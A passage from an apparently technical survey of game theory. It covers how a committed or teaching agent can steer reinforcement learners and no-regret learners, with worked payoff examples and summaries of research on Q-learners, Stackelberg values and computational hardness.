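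Brafman and Tennenholtz's hardwired punishers escape the objection because they don't decide whether to punish. This suits software better than people, but the objection then applies to the agent's owner, who may be able to rewrite the program. Press and Dyson describe a player who fixes her strategy and has "gone to lunch". Her opponent gains nothing by resisting, because she isn't there to respond. If he thinks she is still watching and may change her strategy, he has reason to resist, and the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. An owner who keeps the power to intervene can correct mistakes, but also gives the other agents a reason to resist.

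A binding commitment also has to be visible. The other agents might read the program, hear about it from a source they trust, or infer it from play. Inference is easy when the leader always plays D and harder when it mixes. If the leader mixes evenly, a follower that watches 100 rounds has an almost 50 per cent chance of seeing U more than half the time, and it will then wrongly answer with L. The leader can cut this chance to about 2 per cent by playing U only 40 per cent of the time, which lowers its payoff against R from 3.5 to 3.4.

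Some AI agents notice changes of behaviour quickly. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, put language-model agents up against 240 established strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that they responded to a switch of strategy within a few rounds. A commitment that such agents can read from play may need little announcement, though detecting a strategy is one thing and giving in to it another. (What a learning agent does against a fixed opponent belongs to "Acting against a learner that minimises regret".)

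Repetition can make a commitment credible without hardwiring. Suppose the leader in the U and D game can change its action each round, and the follower plays R until it sees U, then plays L from then on. Switching to U gives the leader 4 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 1, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. If there is always at least an even chance of another round, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so the leader keeps playing D out of self-interest. The follower's threat is also credible, because U and L are best responses to each other. This argument fails if the last round is known, because the leader would switch to U in that round, the follower would anticipate it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. In this simple form, repetition also supports only the pure commitment to D. A leader that claimed to be mixing would have to play U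 about half the time, and the follower could not tell whether a given U was part of the mix or a breach of the commitment.

Experiments with human players suggest that this kind of self-enforcement matters. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players tried to use extortion to earn more than their partners. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts led cooperation to break down.

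Unequal power can also help extortion succeed. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power because they could have a partner replaced. Thirteen of these 29 players became extortioners. They cooperated in 37.1 per cent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59.2 per cent. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1 cents. Players with the same power who did not extort earned 22.1 cents.

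## Teaching an agent that learns from its rewards

The interested party can influence a reinforcement learner that perceives only its own rewards, because the controlled agent's actions partly determine those rewards. Announcing a threat or a commitment has no effect on such a learner.

Brafman and Tennenholtz call this *embedded teaching*. The controlled agent is a teacher that knows the game, and the uncontrolled agent is a student that discovers it by playing. The teacher acts in the same environment as the student and gives no instructions or demonstrations. For example, if two mobile robots cannot communicate, the one that knows the area can block the other whenever it heads in the wrong direction.

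### Which games can be taught

Suppose the student chooses between actions 1 and 2, the teacher chooses between I and II, and the teacher wants the student to learn action 1. The letters stand for the student's payoffs.

| | Teacher plays I | Teacher plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Student plays 1** | a | b |
| **Student plays 2** | c | d |

Leaving ties aside, and allowing for a swap of the teacher's two actions, every such game falls into one of four classes.

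| Student's payoffs | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|
| a > c and b > d | The student learns action 1 anyway |
| Only one of a > c and b > d holds | Always play the action against which action 1 pays more |
| c and d are both higher than a and b | Nothing works |
| c > a > d > b | No constant action works, but a varying one may |

Even when the student would learn action 1 anyway, the teacher can speed up learning by choosing the column where action 1 has the larger advantage. Brafman and Tennenholtz call the constant action that works in the second class *preemption*. The commitment to the fast provider is an example, and it works on any student that tries both providers often enough.

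In the third class, the worst payoff from action 2 is higher than the best payoff from action 1. Even a far-sighted student won't settle on action 1, because it can always earn more by sticking to action 2.

The last class is the prisoner's dilemma, with action 1 as cooperation. Brafman and Tennenholtz used these payoffs for the student in their experiments:

| | Teacher cooperates | Teacher defects |
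|---|---|---|
| **Student cooperates** | 10 | −13 |
| **Student defects** | 13 | −6 |

Defection gives the student a higher payoff whatever the teacher does, so preemption fails. But the teacher can make cooperation look better by matching the student's action, because the student then gets 10 for cooperating and −6 for defecting. They move at the same time, so the teacher has to predict that action. If it matches a fraction m of the student's cooperative moves and the same fraction of its defections, cooperation gives the student 10m − 13(1 − m) on average and defection gives −6m + 13(1 − m). Cooperation has the higher average payoff when m is above 26/42, or about 62 per cent.

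### Teaching as a decision process

The simpler of the two students in the experiments is a *blind Q-learner*, which cannot see what the teacher does or remember its own past actions. It keeps one number for each action, q(C) for cooperating and q(D) for defecting, as an estimate of what the action pays. After each round it updates the number for the action it took:

new q = 0.9 × old q + 0.1 × reward

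The weight of 0.1 on the latest reward is the *learning rate*. The student cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp((q(D) − q(C)) / T))

where T, the *temperature*, sets how random its choice is. If q(C) is 10 and q(D) is −6, the student is almost certain to cooperate at a temperature of 1, but it cooperates only 83 per cent of the time at 10 and 55 per cent at 75.

Suppose that q(C) is 2, q(D) is 1 and the temperature is 1, so the student has a 73 per cent chance of cooperating. If the teacher cooperates, q(C) rises to 2.8 if the student cooperates, and q(D) rises to 2.2 if the student defects. If the teacher defects, q(C) falls to 0.5 if the student cooperates, and q(D) falls to 0.3 if the student defects. Averaged over the student's two possible actions, its chance of cooperating in the next round is about 75 per cent if the teacher cooperates now and 50 per cent if the teacher defects.

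The teacher needs only the two current values for this calculation, because the history of the game affects the student only through them. This makes teaching a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which the current state and the decision maker's action fix the probabilities of the next state. Here the states are the student's internal states, and the actions are the teacher's. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the student's next state depends only on its current state and what both agents just did, that the student chooses its action, perhaps randomly, based only on its current state, and that the teacher knows that state. The teacher can work out the state without looking inside the student if it knows the starting values and the update rule, by repeating the student's calculations after each round.

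The teacher wants to maximise

Σ γᵏ · Pr(student cooperates in round k)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives earlier rounds more weight. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the best policy for the decision process is also the best teaching policy. Its value is an upper bound on the cooperation that any agent in the teacher's position could get from this student, since a teacher with less information cannot do better. They describe this bound as a property of the learning algorithm, which measures how far others can influence it. It also depends on the game, because even the best teacher achieves little where the payoffs make teaching hopeless.

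To compute a policy, they divided the possible pairs of values into about 40,000 states, equivalent to 200 levels for each value. This took 12 hours to solve on a workstation of the time. The resulting policy is only approximately optimal, so its success gives a lower bound on how much influence is possible.

At temperatures of 1 or below, this policy brought the student close to full cooperation, while two blind Q-learners playing each other reached only about 80 per cent. The results changed abruptly at a temperature of around 2.5. A more random student is harder to predict, so the teacher cannot match its actions reliably. The policy also worked very well when the temperature started at 75 and fell over time. It dropped below 1 after 48 rounds, so the student was predictable for most of the game.

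### Tit-for-tat and the student's memory

A teacher without a model of the student can guess that the student will repeat its last action, and so play tit-for-tat. Brafman and Tennenholtz found that this worked poorly with the blind Q-learner.

Because tit-for-tat responds one move late, it can penalize a student for cooperating and reward it for defecting. Suppose a simplified student always takes the action with the higher value, both values start at zero, and the student happens to defect first. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, so the student gets 13 and q(D) rises to 1.3. The teacher then defects, and after two payoffs of −6, q(D) falls to −0.09. Cooperation now has the higher value, so the student tries it, but the teacher is still responding to the last defection and the student gets −13. The student goes back to defecting just as the teacher responds to its one act of cooperation,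 and gets 13.

Every later attempt ends the same way. After six attempts, q(C) is −6.1, below the −6 reward for mutual defection, and the student never cooperates again. A teacher that knew the student's values would have cooperated at the first attempt, raising q(C) to 1, and the student would have kept cooperating. Tit-for-tat would also have worked if the student had happened to cooperate first.

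Brafman and Tennenholtz tried a more lenient version of tit-for-tat, in which the teacher defects only after the student defects twice in a row. They reasoned that leaving a defection unpunished is sometimes better than punishing it at the wrong time, which can discourage the student from cooperating. This version did better than tit-for-tat, but its results were still disappointing.

Tit-for-tat did much better with a student that remembers the last round. This student is a full *Q-learner*, which keeps separate values for each of the four possible outcomes of that round and also takes future rewards into account. If it takes action a in state s, receives a reward R and arrives in state s′, it updates as follows:

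new q(s, a) = 0.9 × old q(s, a) + 0.1 × (R + 0.9 × highest q in s′)

The 0.9 inside the brackets is the *discount factor*, the weight that the student gives to the next round relative to the current one. Defecting against a cooperating teacher still earns the student 13 points, but the teacher then defects, and in that state both of the student's actions lose points. The student learns to count this loss against defection, so the teacher's delayed response now works as a punishment. At this discount factor, always cooperating with tit-for-tat is worth 100 points, while always defecting is worth −41.

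Cooperation rose with the temperature and reached almost 100 per cent above 3.0, apparently because the student has to experiment to discover that cooperation brings higher rewards. When the temperature was very low, or fell during the game, the student cooperated less with tit-for-tat than with another Q-learner. A longer memory also made teaching less successful. Tit-for-tat's next move depends entirely on the last round, so the extra memory only slowed learning.

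Tit-for-tat doesn't teach every student with a memory to cooperate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats finding the best response to tit-for-tat as a decision problem with two states, one for each move that tit-for-tat can make next. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best response at a discount factor of 0.6 is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. Alternating is worth 7.81 and constant cooperation 7.5, so a student that learned perfectly would learn to alternate. Constant cooperation is the best response in that game only if the discount factor is at least two thirds.

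Brafman and Tennenholtz also looked for a quick way to predict whether tit-for-tat would succeed. They assume that the student is at first equally likely to take either action, and they ignore everything after the next round. If the student cooperates, it gets a or b now, and then a or c when the teacher copies its cooperation. If it defects, it gets c or d now, and then b or d. The predictor is the difference between the two sums:

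DIF = a + b + γ(a + c) − (c + d + γ(b + d))

Here γ is the student's discount factor. For the payoffs in the experiments and a discount factor of 0.9,

DIF = 10 − 13 + 0.9 × 23 − (13 − 6 − 0.9 × 19) = 17.7 + 10.1 = 27.8

In simulations with various payoffs and discount factors, the cooperation rate was nearly always below 20 per cent when DIF was negative and mostly above 65 per cent when it was more than 8. Between 0 and 8, DIF was a poor predictor of the cooperation rate. A blind student ignores the future, so its discount factor is effectively 0. DIF is then −10, which is consistent with tit-for-tat's failure.

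The threshold of 8 applies only to payoffs of roughly this size. If every payoff were a tenth as large, the strategic problem would be the same but DIF would be 2.78. The student would also act more randomly at any given temperature, so the threshold and the success rate might not hold.

People also teach strategically. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) reports experimental evidence that some players forecast how others will learn and act on those forecasts. In one experiment it describes, players used teaching to help their opponents converge to a Nash equilibrium.

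### When to stop teaching

So far, only the student's behaviour has mattered. In another of Brafman and Tennenholtz's experiments, the teacher's own actions matter too. Two agents push a block for 10,000 rounds, each pushing either hard or gently. Both are rewarded for the distance it moves, but pushing hard takes effort.

| | Teacher pushes hard | Teacher pushes gently |
|---|---|---|
| **Student pushes hard** | 3, 3 | 2, 6 |
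| **Student pushes gently** | 6, 2 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the student's payoff. Preemption works here because, if the teacher always pushes gently, the student earns 2 by pushing hard and 1 by pushing gently, so it learns to push hard. But the interested party wants to move the block as far as possible, and a teacher that never pushes hard limits the total to 10,000 out of a possible 20,000. Two blind learners without a teacher reached only 7,618.

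The teacher can do much better by pushing gently for K rounds and then pushing hard for the rest of the game. If the student pushed hard throughout, the total would be 20,000 − K. After the switch, the student could earn 6 instead of 3 by pushing gently, but it learns this slowly. Its learning rate in this experiment is 0.001, and it updates its value for gentle pushing only when it pushes gently. If that value starts at 1, it takes 511 gentle pushes to reach 3. The student's hard pushes also now earn 3 instead of 2, which reinforces hard pushing.

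If K is too small, the student learns to leave the hard work to the teacher. If K is too large, the teacher wastes rounds in which it could have pushed hard. In the simulations, performance changed sharply near the best K. The method relies on the game ending before the student learns that it would do better by pushing gently.

### When the student's state is hidden

All these experiments use two-by-two games, and the optimal policy requires a student that the teacher can simulate exactly. Even the simplest Q-learner with a memory has eight values, two for each outcome of the last round. With 200 levels for each value, the teacher's decision process would have about 10¹⁸ states, so Brafman and Tennenholtz could not compute an approximately optimal policy for it. They also note that if the teacher doesn't know the student's state, the problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision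 process, in which the teacher must act on probabilities. The methods of the time could solve only very small problems of this kind.

A teacher that knows the learning rule can often work out the hidden values. In *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024), the controlled agent runs a copy of a blind learner's updates, using the actions it observes and its knowledge of the payoffs. A wrong guess about an action's starting value has a limited effect, because the error shrinks each time the learner takes that action, but a wrong guess about the learning rate can keep producing errors.

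Their controlled agent maximises its own payoff instead of the learner's cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, two learners cooperated 95 per cent of the time. When the controlled agent replaced one of them, the frequency of cooperation fell to 60 per cent and that agent's payoff rose from 0.104 to 0.205, because it got the learner to cooperate while it defected. When the controlled agent and two learners had aligned goals, the same method raised each agent's average payoff from 0.159 to 0.240. Learners may also cooperate without a teacher, as the two in the prisoner's dilemma did. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) derives a boundary that predicts when learners with a one-round memory will cooperate.

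Arslantas and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from rounding the learner's values to a grid. With the settings of their prisoner's dilemma, however, this limit is larger than any payoff the agent could collect unless every state lies within about 0.0003 of a grid point. Their grid is much coarser than that, so the support for it comes from the simulations.

A neural network can replace the grid when the learner has too many values for one. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker against a Q-learner that defends three connected assets. The network takes 36 of the defender's values as input and estimates how favourable the situation is for the attacker. The attacker significantly outperformed the defender, but it was given the defender's learning rule and the whole game, so this work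 relaxes only the limit on how many values the learner can have.

If the rule itself is unknown, the controlled agent has to infer it from behaviour. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) assumes that the other agent responds to a limited but unknown number of past rounds, and treats those rounds as the state. In a two-action game, five rounds of memory give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories. A blind Q-learner fits this assumption only approximately, since its values retain a trace of every reward it has received. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies adaptive opponents when the state of the game is hidden as well. It points out that standard measures of a learner's performance assume the environment would have behaved the same whatever the learner did, which is false if the opponent adapts. (Controlled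 agents that discover by training how to shape other learners belong to "Policies trained to shape how others learn".)

Robots that interact with people face a harder version of this problem because nobody can write down a person's learning rule. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021), the controlled agent simplifies the problem by acting to keep the other agent's hidden strategy the same from one interaction to the next, so it can learn as if it were facing a fixed opponent.

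However, people's responses can change over time. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator met an autonomous car 36 times. The car was programmed to make them slow down, using a fixed model of how they would respond. At first they often yielded, but by the end the online participants passed the car more often and the drivers in the simulator covered more distance. The exception was the roundabout in the online study, where people rarely yielded even at first.

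Their alternative treats both the person's current strategy and how that strategy changes as hidden parts of the state. The robot updates its estimates of both during the interaction and considers how its actions will affect later encounters. In studies with 11 and 20 participants, this approach maintained the robot's influence across more than 25 interactions better than earlier methods did.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of planning fast enough for a real car, at about 0.11 seconds per step. Its controller keeps many guesses about the driver's current strategy and about how willing the driver thinks the car is to yield. It gives more weight to guesses that fit the driver's behaviour, and plans from the weighted average. Thirty people each drove 20 merges with each of three versions of the controller. Drivers increasingly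 took advantage of the version that yielded predictably. An unpredictable version and one that switched between the two styles both limited this. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the predictable version, 3 for the switching version and 2 for the unpredictable one.

In simulation, even a predictably assertive car failed to hold drivers back. This is weak evidence against predictable commitments, because Mun and colleagues had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive when the car was predictable. It is also unclear how well the controller inferred what the human participants believed. The researchers could not observe those beliefs, so they checked the controller's estimates against values they had reconstructed using the same assumptions about how drivers think.

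## Acting against a learner that minimises regret

A teacher that plans against a student's update rule has to know that rule, but a controlled agent can steer a learner while knowing much less. It may know only that the learner will do about as well over the whole game as if it had repeated its best single action. The controlled agent can then act so that the action it wants from the learner is the best one to repeat, and wait for the learner to adopt it.

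### Regret and the algorithms that keep it low

Suppose a game lasts T rounds (T no longer stands for temperature), and in round t the controlled agent plays aₜ and the learner plays bₜ. The learner's *regret* is

max over b of Σ U₂(aₜ, b) − Σ U₂(aₜ, bₜ)

where both sums run over all the rounds. This is how much more the learner would have earned by repeating its best single action. In the U and D commitment game, the learner earns 1 for answering U with L or D with R, and 0 otherwise. If the controlled agent plays U 60 times and D 40 times, the learner could have earned 60 by always playing L. If it actually earned 55, its regret is 5.

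A learner is *no-regret* if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the other agent does, so that regret per round goes to zero. For standard algorithms, regret grows roughly with the square root of T, which is 100 for 10,000 rounds. The regret calculation holds the other agent's actions fixed, so it ignores what that agent would have done if the learner had behaved differently. This omission makes the learner open to steering.

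*Swap regret* is a more demanding measure:

max over π of Σ [U₂(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − U₂(aₜ, bₜ)]

Here π is a rule that replaces each action with the same or another action, such as "play R wherever L was played, and change nothing else". If a learner has no swap regret, no such rule would have raised its payoff much. Each of its actions was therefore close to the best single choice for the rounds in which it played that action.

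Many standard algorithms rely on running totals. Let Sₜ(b) be the total that action b would have earned before round t. *Multiplicative weights*, also called Hedge, plays b with probability

exp(η Sₜ(b)) / Σ exp(η Sₜ(b′))

where the sum runs over all the learner's actions and η is the learning rate. The formula has the same shape as the Q-learner's choice rule in the last section, but here old rewards never fade. If η is 0.01 and L is 100 points ahead of R, the learner plays L 73 per cent of the time. If L is 500 points ahead, the learner plays it more than 99 per cent of the time.

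Multiplicative weights is a special case of *follow-the-regularised-leader* (FTRL), which plays the mixed strategy y that maximises

η Σ y(b) Sₜ(b) − h(y)

The first term favours actions with high totals. The second, the *regulariser* h, penalises strategies that put most of their weight on a few actions. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) lists several choices of h. Setting it to Σ y(b) log y(b) gives multiplicative weights. Setting it to half the sum of the squared probabilities gives a learner that can give weak actions zero probability. With η at 0.01, that learner stops playing R once L is 100 points ahead.

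The wider class of *mean-based* learners includes multiplicative weights, and FTRL more generally under suitable learning rates. In a game of T rounds, a learner is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff so far is more than γT behind another's, and γ must shrink towards zero as T grows. If γ is 0.01 and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the learner plays an action that is more than 100 points behind with probability at most 1 per cent.

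### Earning the Stackelberg value

In the commitment game, the controlled agent earns 2 at the equilibrium and has a Stackelberg value of 3.5. Suppose it plays U with probability 0.5 − e in every round. The learner then expects 0.5 − e from L and 0.5 + e from R, so each time it plays L it loses 2e on average compared with R. These losses cannot add up to more than its regret, so

expected number of times the learner plays L ≤ regret / (2e)

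With 10,000 rounds, a regret of 100 and e = 0.1, the learner plays L at most 500 times on average. The controlled agent gets 3.4 per round against R and 1.4 against L, so it averages at least 3.4 − 2 × 500/10,000 = 3.3. The controlled agent never announces its strategy, and the proof does not depend on the learner's algorithm.

A larger e moves the mix further from the ideal one, which lowers the controlled agent's payoff by e per round. But with a smaller e, each mistake adds less to the learner's regret, so the learner can make more of them. In this example the losses from these two effects are equal at e = 0.1, which is the best choice. Over a million rounds with a regret of 1,000, the best e is about 0.03 and the guarantee rises to about 3.44.

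*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves this for every two-player game in which none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The controlled agent combines its Stackelberg strategy with a small amount of another mixed strategy, against which the action it wants the learner to take is strictly the learner's best. The assumption ensures that such a mixed strategy exists. If L and R always gave the learner the same payoff, the learner could play L forever without regret, and the controlled agent could not change that.

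### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues also identify three cases in which the controlled agent cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run, even if it reacts to what the learner does. These are constant-sum games (where the two payoffs always add up to the same number), games against a learner with no swap regret, and games in which the learner has only two actions. The controlled agent in the commitment game therefore cannot average more than 3.5.

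With three actions, the controlled agent can get a higher payoff against a mean-based learner. The next game adapts their example, with a small payoff set to 0.1. The first number in each cell is the controlled agent's payoff.

| | Learner picks Left | Learner picks Mid | Learner picks Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controlled agent picks Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Controlled agent picks Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

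The controlled agent prefers the bottom right outcome, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid. At exactly half, Right is also a best response, and if the learner plays it, the controlled agent averages 0, its Stackelberg value.

The controlled agent can do better by playing Top for the first 5,000 rounds and Bottom for the next 5,000. Suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. After the first half, Left has a total of 500, Right has 0 and Mid has −5,000. After the switch to Bottom, Left loses a point per round and falls to 0 after 500 rounds. Right then has the highest total until the end of the game, because Mid needs all 5,000 rounds to return to 0. The controlled agent earns 2 in each of the last 4,500 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the game. A real mean-based learner doesn't reliably choose the leading action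 while totals are close, which lowers the controlled agent's average in a short game. In Deng and colleagues' version, the average approaches 1 as the game gets longer.

The learner earns 0 in total and has no regret, since always playing Mid or Right would also have earned 0 and always playing Left would have earned −4,500. But its swap regret is 4,500, because it would have gained a point in each of the last 4,500 rounds by playing Mid instead of Right.

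The proof that having no swap regret protects the learner generalises this observation. If the learner has no swap regret, each action b it played was nearly a best response to the controlled agent's average mix of actions over the rounds in which the learner played b. The controlled agent therefore earned little more per round in those rounds than it could have earned by committing to that mix, and committing earns at most the Stackelberg value. A learner with only two actions gets this protection from having no ordinary regret. Its only swaps are switching everything to one action, switching everything to the other, and exchanging the two. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so a two-action learner with no ordinary regret has no swap regret either.

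Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, bound what a controlled agent can earn against any no-regret learner. They use a linear program to find the long-run pattern of joint play that is most profitable for the controlled agent while leaving the learner without regret. In the game above, the bound is about 1.05 per round, so the simple two-stage plan already earns most of it. They also construct, for every game, a no-regret learner against which the controlled agent reaches the bound. Unlike ordinary learning software, that learner follows an agreed schedule and abandons it if the other side does. In some games, the bound is above the Stackelberg value, but the controlled agent cannot exceed that value against any mean-based learner. This is because the most profitable pattern can include dominated actions, which mean-based learners hardly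 ever play.

### How hard it is to compute the best plan

Deng and colleagues describe finding the best plan against a mean-based learner as a control problem. The learner's running totals are the state, and each action by the controlled agent changes the state. The learner's behaviour changes whenever a different total becomes the highest. Deng and colleagues leave open how to solve this problem.

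*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) shows that, unless P = NP, no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of rounds, T, can always find a sequence of actions that comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best one. P = NP would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The result holds for a multiplicative-weights learner, even when the controlled agent knows both payoff tables, T and the learner's learning rate. The proof encodes a travelling-salesman problem with distances of 1 and 2 as a game. It works even when the learner adapts very slowly, with a learning rate as small as 1/T^0.99.

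Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the result to all mean-based learners and to controlled agents that may mix their actions. They start from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. In their game, the controlled agent first "activates" a point, which raises the total of a learner action that benefits the controlled agent. It then "harvests" the point, earning rewards while that total falls. Activating two linked points also raises the total of an alarm action, and the controlled agent earns nothing when the learner plays it. A large set of unlinked points can therefore be recovered from a profitable plan, and even approximating the size of the largest such set is NP-hard for the networks they use.

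The Stackelberg guarantee still holds despite these results, because a computer can find the Stackelberg strategy quickly. It is hard, however, to get everything that a learner's algorithm would allow. The proofs also use games whose number of actions grows with T, so they don't show that a small fixed game is hard. Assos and colleagues note that researchers have found efficient strategies for games with special structure, including auctions, contracts and persuasion.

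Zero-sum games are easy too. If the controlled agent can compute the learner's current mix, it can play its best response in every round and earn at least the value of the game (its payoff per round at equilibrium). No other plan can beat that value by more than the learner's regret in total, so this plan is nearly optimal. The controlled agent can still earn slightly more than the value because the learner reacts with a delay. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in games such as rock-paper-scissors, an FTRL learner can lose an amount proportional to ηT this way. If η is 0.01 and there are 10,000 rounds, ηT is 100, or 0.01 points per round, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the game.

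### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

The controlled agent in the commitment game had to know that the learner switches from L to R when U becomes less likely than D. If it doesn't know the learner's payoffs, it has to find this point by experiment. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that no method of doing so works against every no-regret learner.

Their proof uses two games that look identical to the controlled agent. With their small constant set at 0.1, the payoffs are:

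| | Controlled agent's payoff | Learner's payoff in game 1 | Learner's payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A against X** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **A against Y** | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **B against X** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B against Y** | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The controlled agent chooses A or B, and the learner chooses X or Y. In game 1, Y is always better for the learner, so the controlled agent's best option is to play B and get 0.1. In game 2, the controlled agent can get almost 0.5 by playing A slightly more than half the time, which makes X the learner's best response.

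Suppose the learner begins by playing Y in either game. To do well in game 1, the controlled agent has to play B in almost every round. If it does the same in game 2, Y is the learner's best response, so the learner has almost no regret and keeps playing Y. The controlled agent never finds out that the learner would have answered a different mix with X, and it earns 0.1 instead of 0.5. To guard against long experiments with A, the learner switches to a standard no-regret algorithm once the controlled agent has lost too much by the standard of game 1. The learner can set this limit so that it still has no regret in the long run.

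The learner in this proof sets its limit using knowledge of how much the controlled agent's method loses in game 1. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that ordinary learning algorithms hide their payoffs. The only difficulty is finding out the learner's payoffs, since a controlled agent that knew them could earn close to its Stackelberg value in either game.

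Zhang and colleagues show that the controlled agent needs only a good enough estimate of which of its mixed strategies make each of the learner's actions best for the learner. It can allow for errors by choosing a mixed strategy well inside the region where the action it wants is best. If the share of rounds it spends learning these regions shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, it can approach its Stackelberg value. With accurate enough estimates, its total shortfall over T rounds is proportional to the square root of the product of T and the learner's regret. A lower bound shows that this rate is essentially the best possible against the whole class of no-regret learners.

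They give two cases in which the learner reveals enough. Both assume that the controlled agent observes the learner's probabilities, not just its actions. In the first, the learner has two actions and always shifts its probabilities towards the better response to the last round. The direction of the shift shows which action is better, so the controlled agent can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. Ten halvings reduce the range to about a thousandth of its original size.

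In the second case, the controlled agent knows the learner's update rule, which belongs to the mirror ascent family. Suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights, a member of this family, with a learning rate of 0.1, and the controlled agent plays U in the commitment game. The ratio of the learner's probability of L to its probability of R then grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105. The controlled agent divides the logarithm of this factor by 0.1 and finds that L's payoff against U is 1 higher than R's. The learner can hide its payoffs by adding random noise to its updates, but the controlled agent can average the noise out over repeated trials. Doubling the noise requires about four times as many trials.

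The time needed depends on how quickly the learner forgets. In Brown and colleagues' method, the controlled agent plays one mixed strategy until the learner settles on a response, then tries the next. Learners with low regret over every stretch of the game, such as those using online gradient descent, respond quickly, so the number of rounds is polynomial in the number of trials. If a learner's regret is low only when measured from the start of the game, the controlled agent may have to play each new strategy long enough to outweigh the learner's whole history, so the number of rounds can be exponential. Even this slower result requires the learner's regret to be low at every point in the game. The learner in Zhang and colleagues' impossibility proof has to meet its regret bound only at the end, which is probably why the two results don't conflict.

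Brown and colleagues also construct a family of games in which whether the search is practical depends on the type of learner. The learner has a best response to each of the controlled agent's M actions, and "safety" actions that do fairly well against several of them at once but give the controlled agent zero payoff. One mean-based algorithm keeps playing safety actions until one of the controlled agent's actions dominates the history. Each new test must therefore outweigh all the earlier ones, so the history grows by a constant factor each time. If that factor were 2, testing 20 actions would take about a million rounds. Against any learner with no swap regret, the controlled agent needs only a number of rounds polynomial in M, because the learner cannot keep playing a safety action for long while a better response is available. The no-swap-regret property, which stops a controlled agent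 from getting more than its Stackelberg value, can thus make that value easier to reach.

### Several learners

The Stackelberg guarantee can fail with two or more learners, because they also respond to each other. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on (T, L) or (B, R), and 0 otherwise. The controlled agent earns 0 if they coordinate on (T, L) and 1 if they coordinate on (B, R). Its Stackelberg value is 1, assuming the learners play the equilibrium it prefers. But the learners can settle on (T, L) without any regret, and the controlled agent then earns 0.

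A more cautious definition of the Stackelberg value assumes the learners play the equilibrium that is worst for the controlled agent. D'Andrea shows that even this value is not guaranteed. In a second game, the learners' payoffs are the same as before, but the controlled agent gets 0 whenever they coordinate, 1 if they play (T, R) and −1 if they play (B, L). The cautious Stackelberg value of this game is 0. But two learners that cycle through (T, L), (B, R) and (B, L) have no regret, and the controlled agent averages −1/3.

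The learners' behaviour in this cycle is a *correlated equilibrium*. If a mediator drew a pair of actions at random from this equilibrium and told each learner only its own action, neither would gain by disobeying. For example, when the first learner is told to play B, the second is equally likely to be playing L or R, so switching to T would not raise the first learner's expected payoff. The learners need no mediator because their shared history coordinates them.

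D'Andrea therefore replaces the Stackelberg value with the *correlated Stackelberg value*, the most the controlled agent can secure by committing to a mix if the learners then play the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it. In the second game this value is −1/3, the same as the controlled agent's payoff from the cycle. The controlled agent can get arbitrarily close to this value in a long enough game, provided the learners have no *internal regret*, a form of swap regret that considers replacing only one action at a time. Low swap regret thus limits what the controlled agent can gain against one learner, but a similar property helps guarantee its payoff when there are several.

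The two examples are extreme. The controlled agent has only one action, so it has no influence at all, and D'Andrea chose the learners' tie-breaking rules to produce these sequences. They disprove the general guarantee but don't show how often it fails in practice. Computation is a further obstacle. Collina and colleagues prove that in repeated games with three players, even approximating what a leader could earn by committing to a program is NP-hard. (Which other outcomes a controlled agent can bring learners to is the subject of "Which behaviours one player can bring learners to".)

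### Whether steering harms the learner

Low regret doesn't mean that the learner benefits from the interaction. In the commitment game, it earns 1 per round at the equilibrium but only about 0.6 when the controlled agent plays U 40 per cent of the time. If the learner always played L, a controlled agent that detected this would do best to return to U, and the learner would earn 1 again. But always playing L against the 40 per cent mix gives the learner a regret of 0.2 per round, so a no-regret algorithm can't keep doing it.

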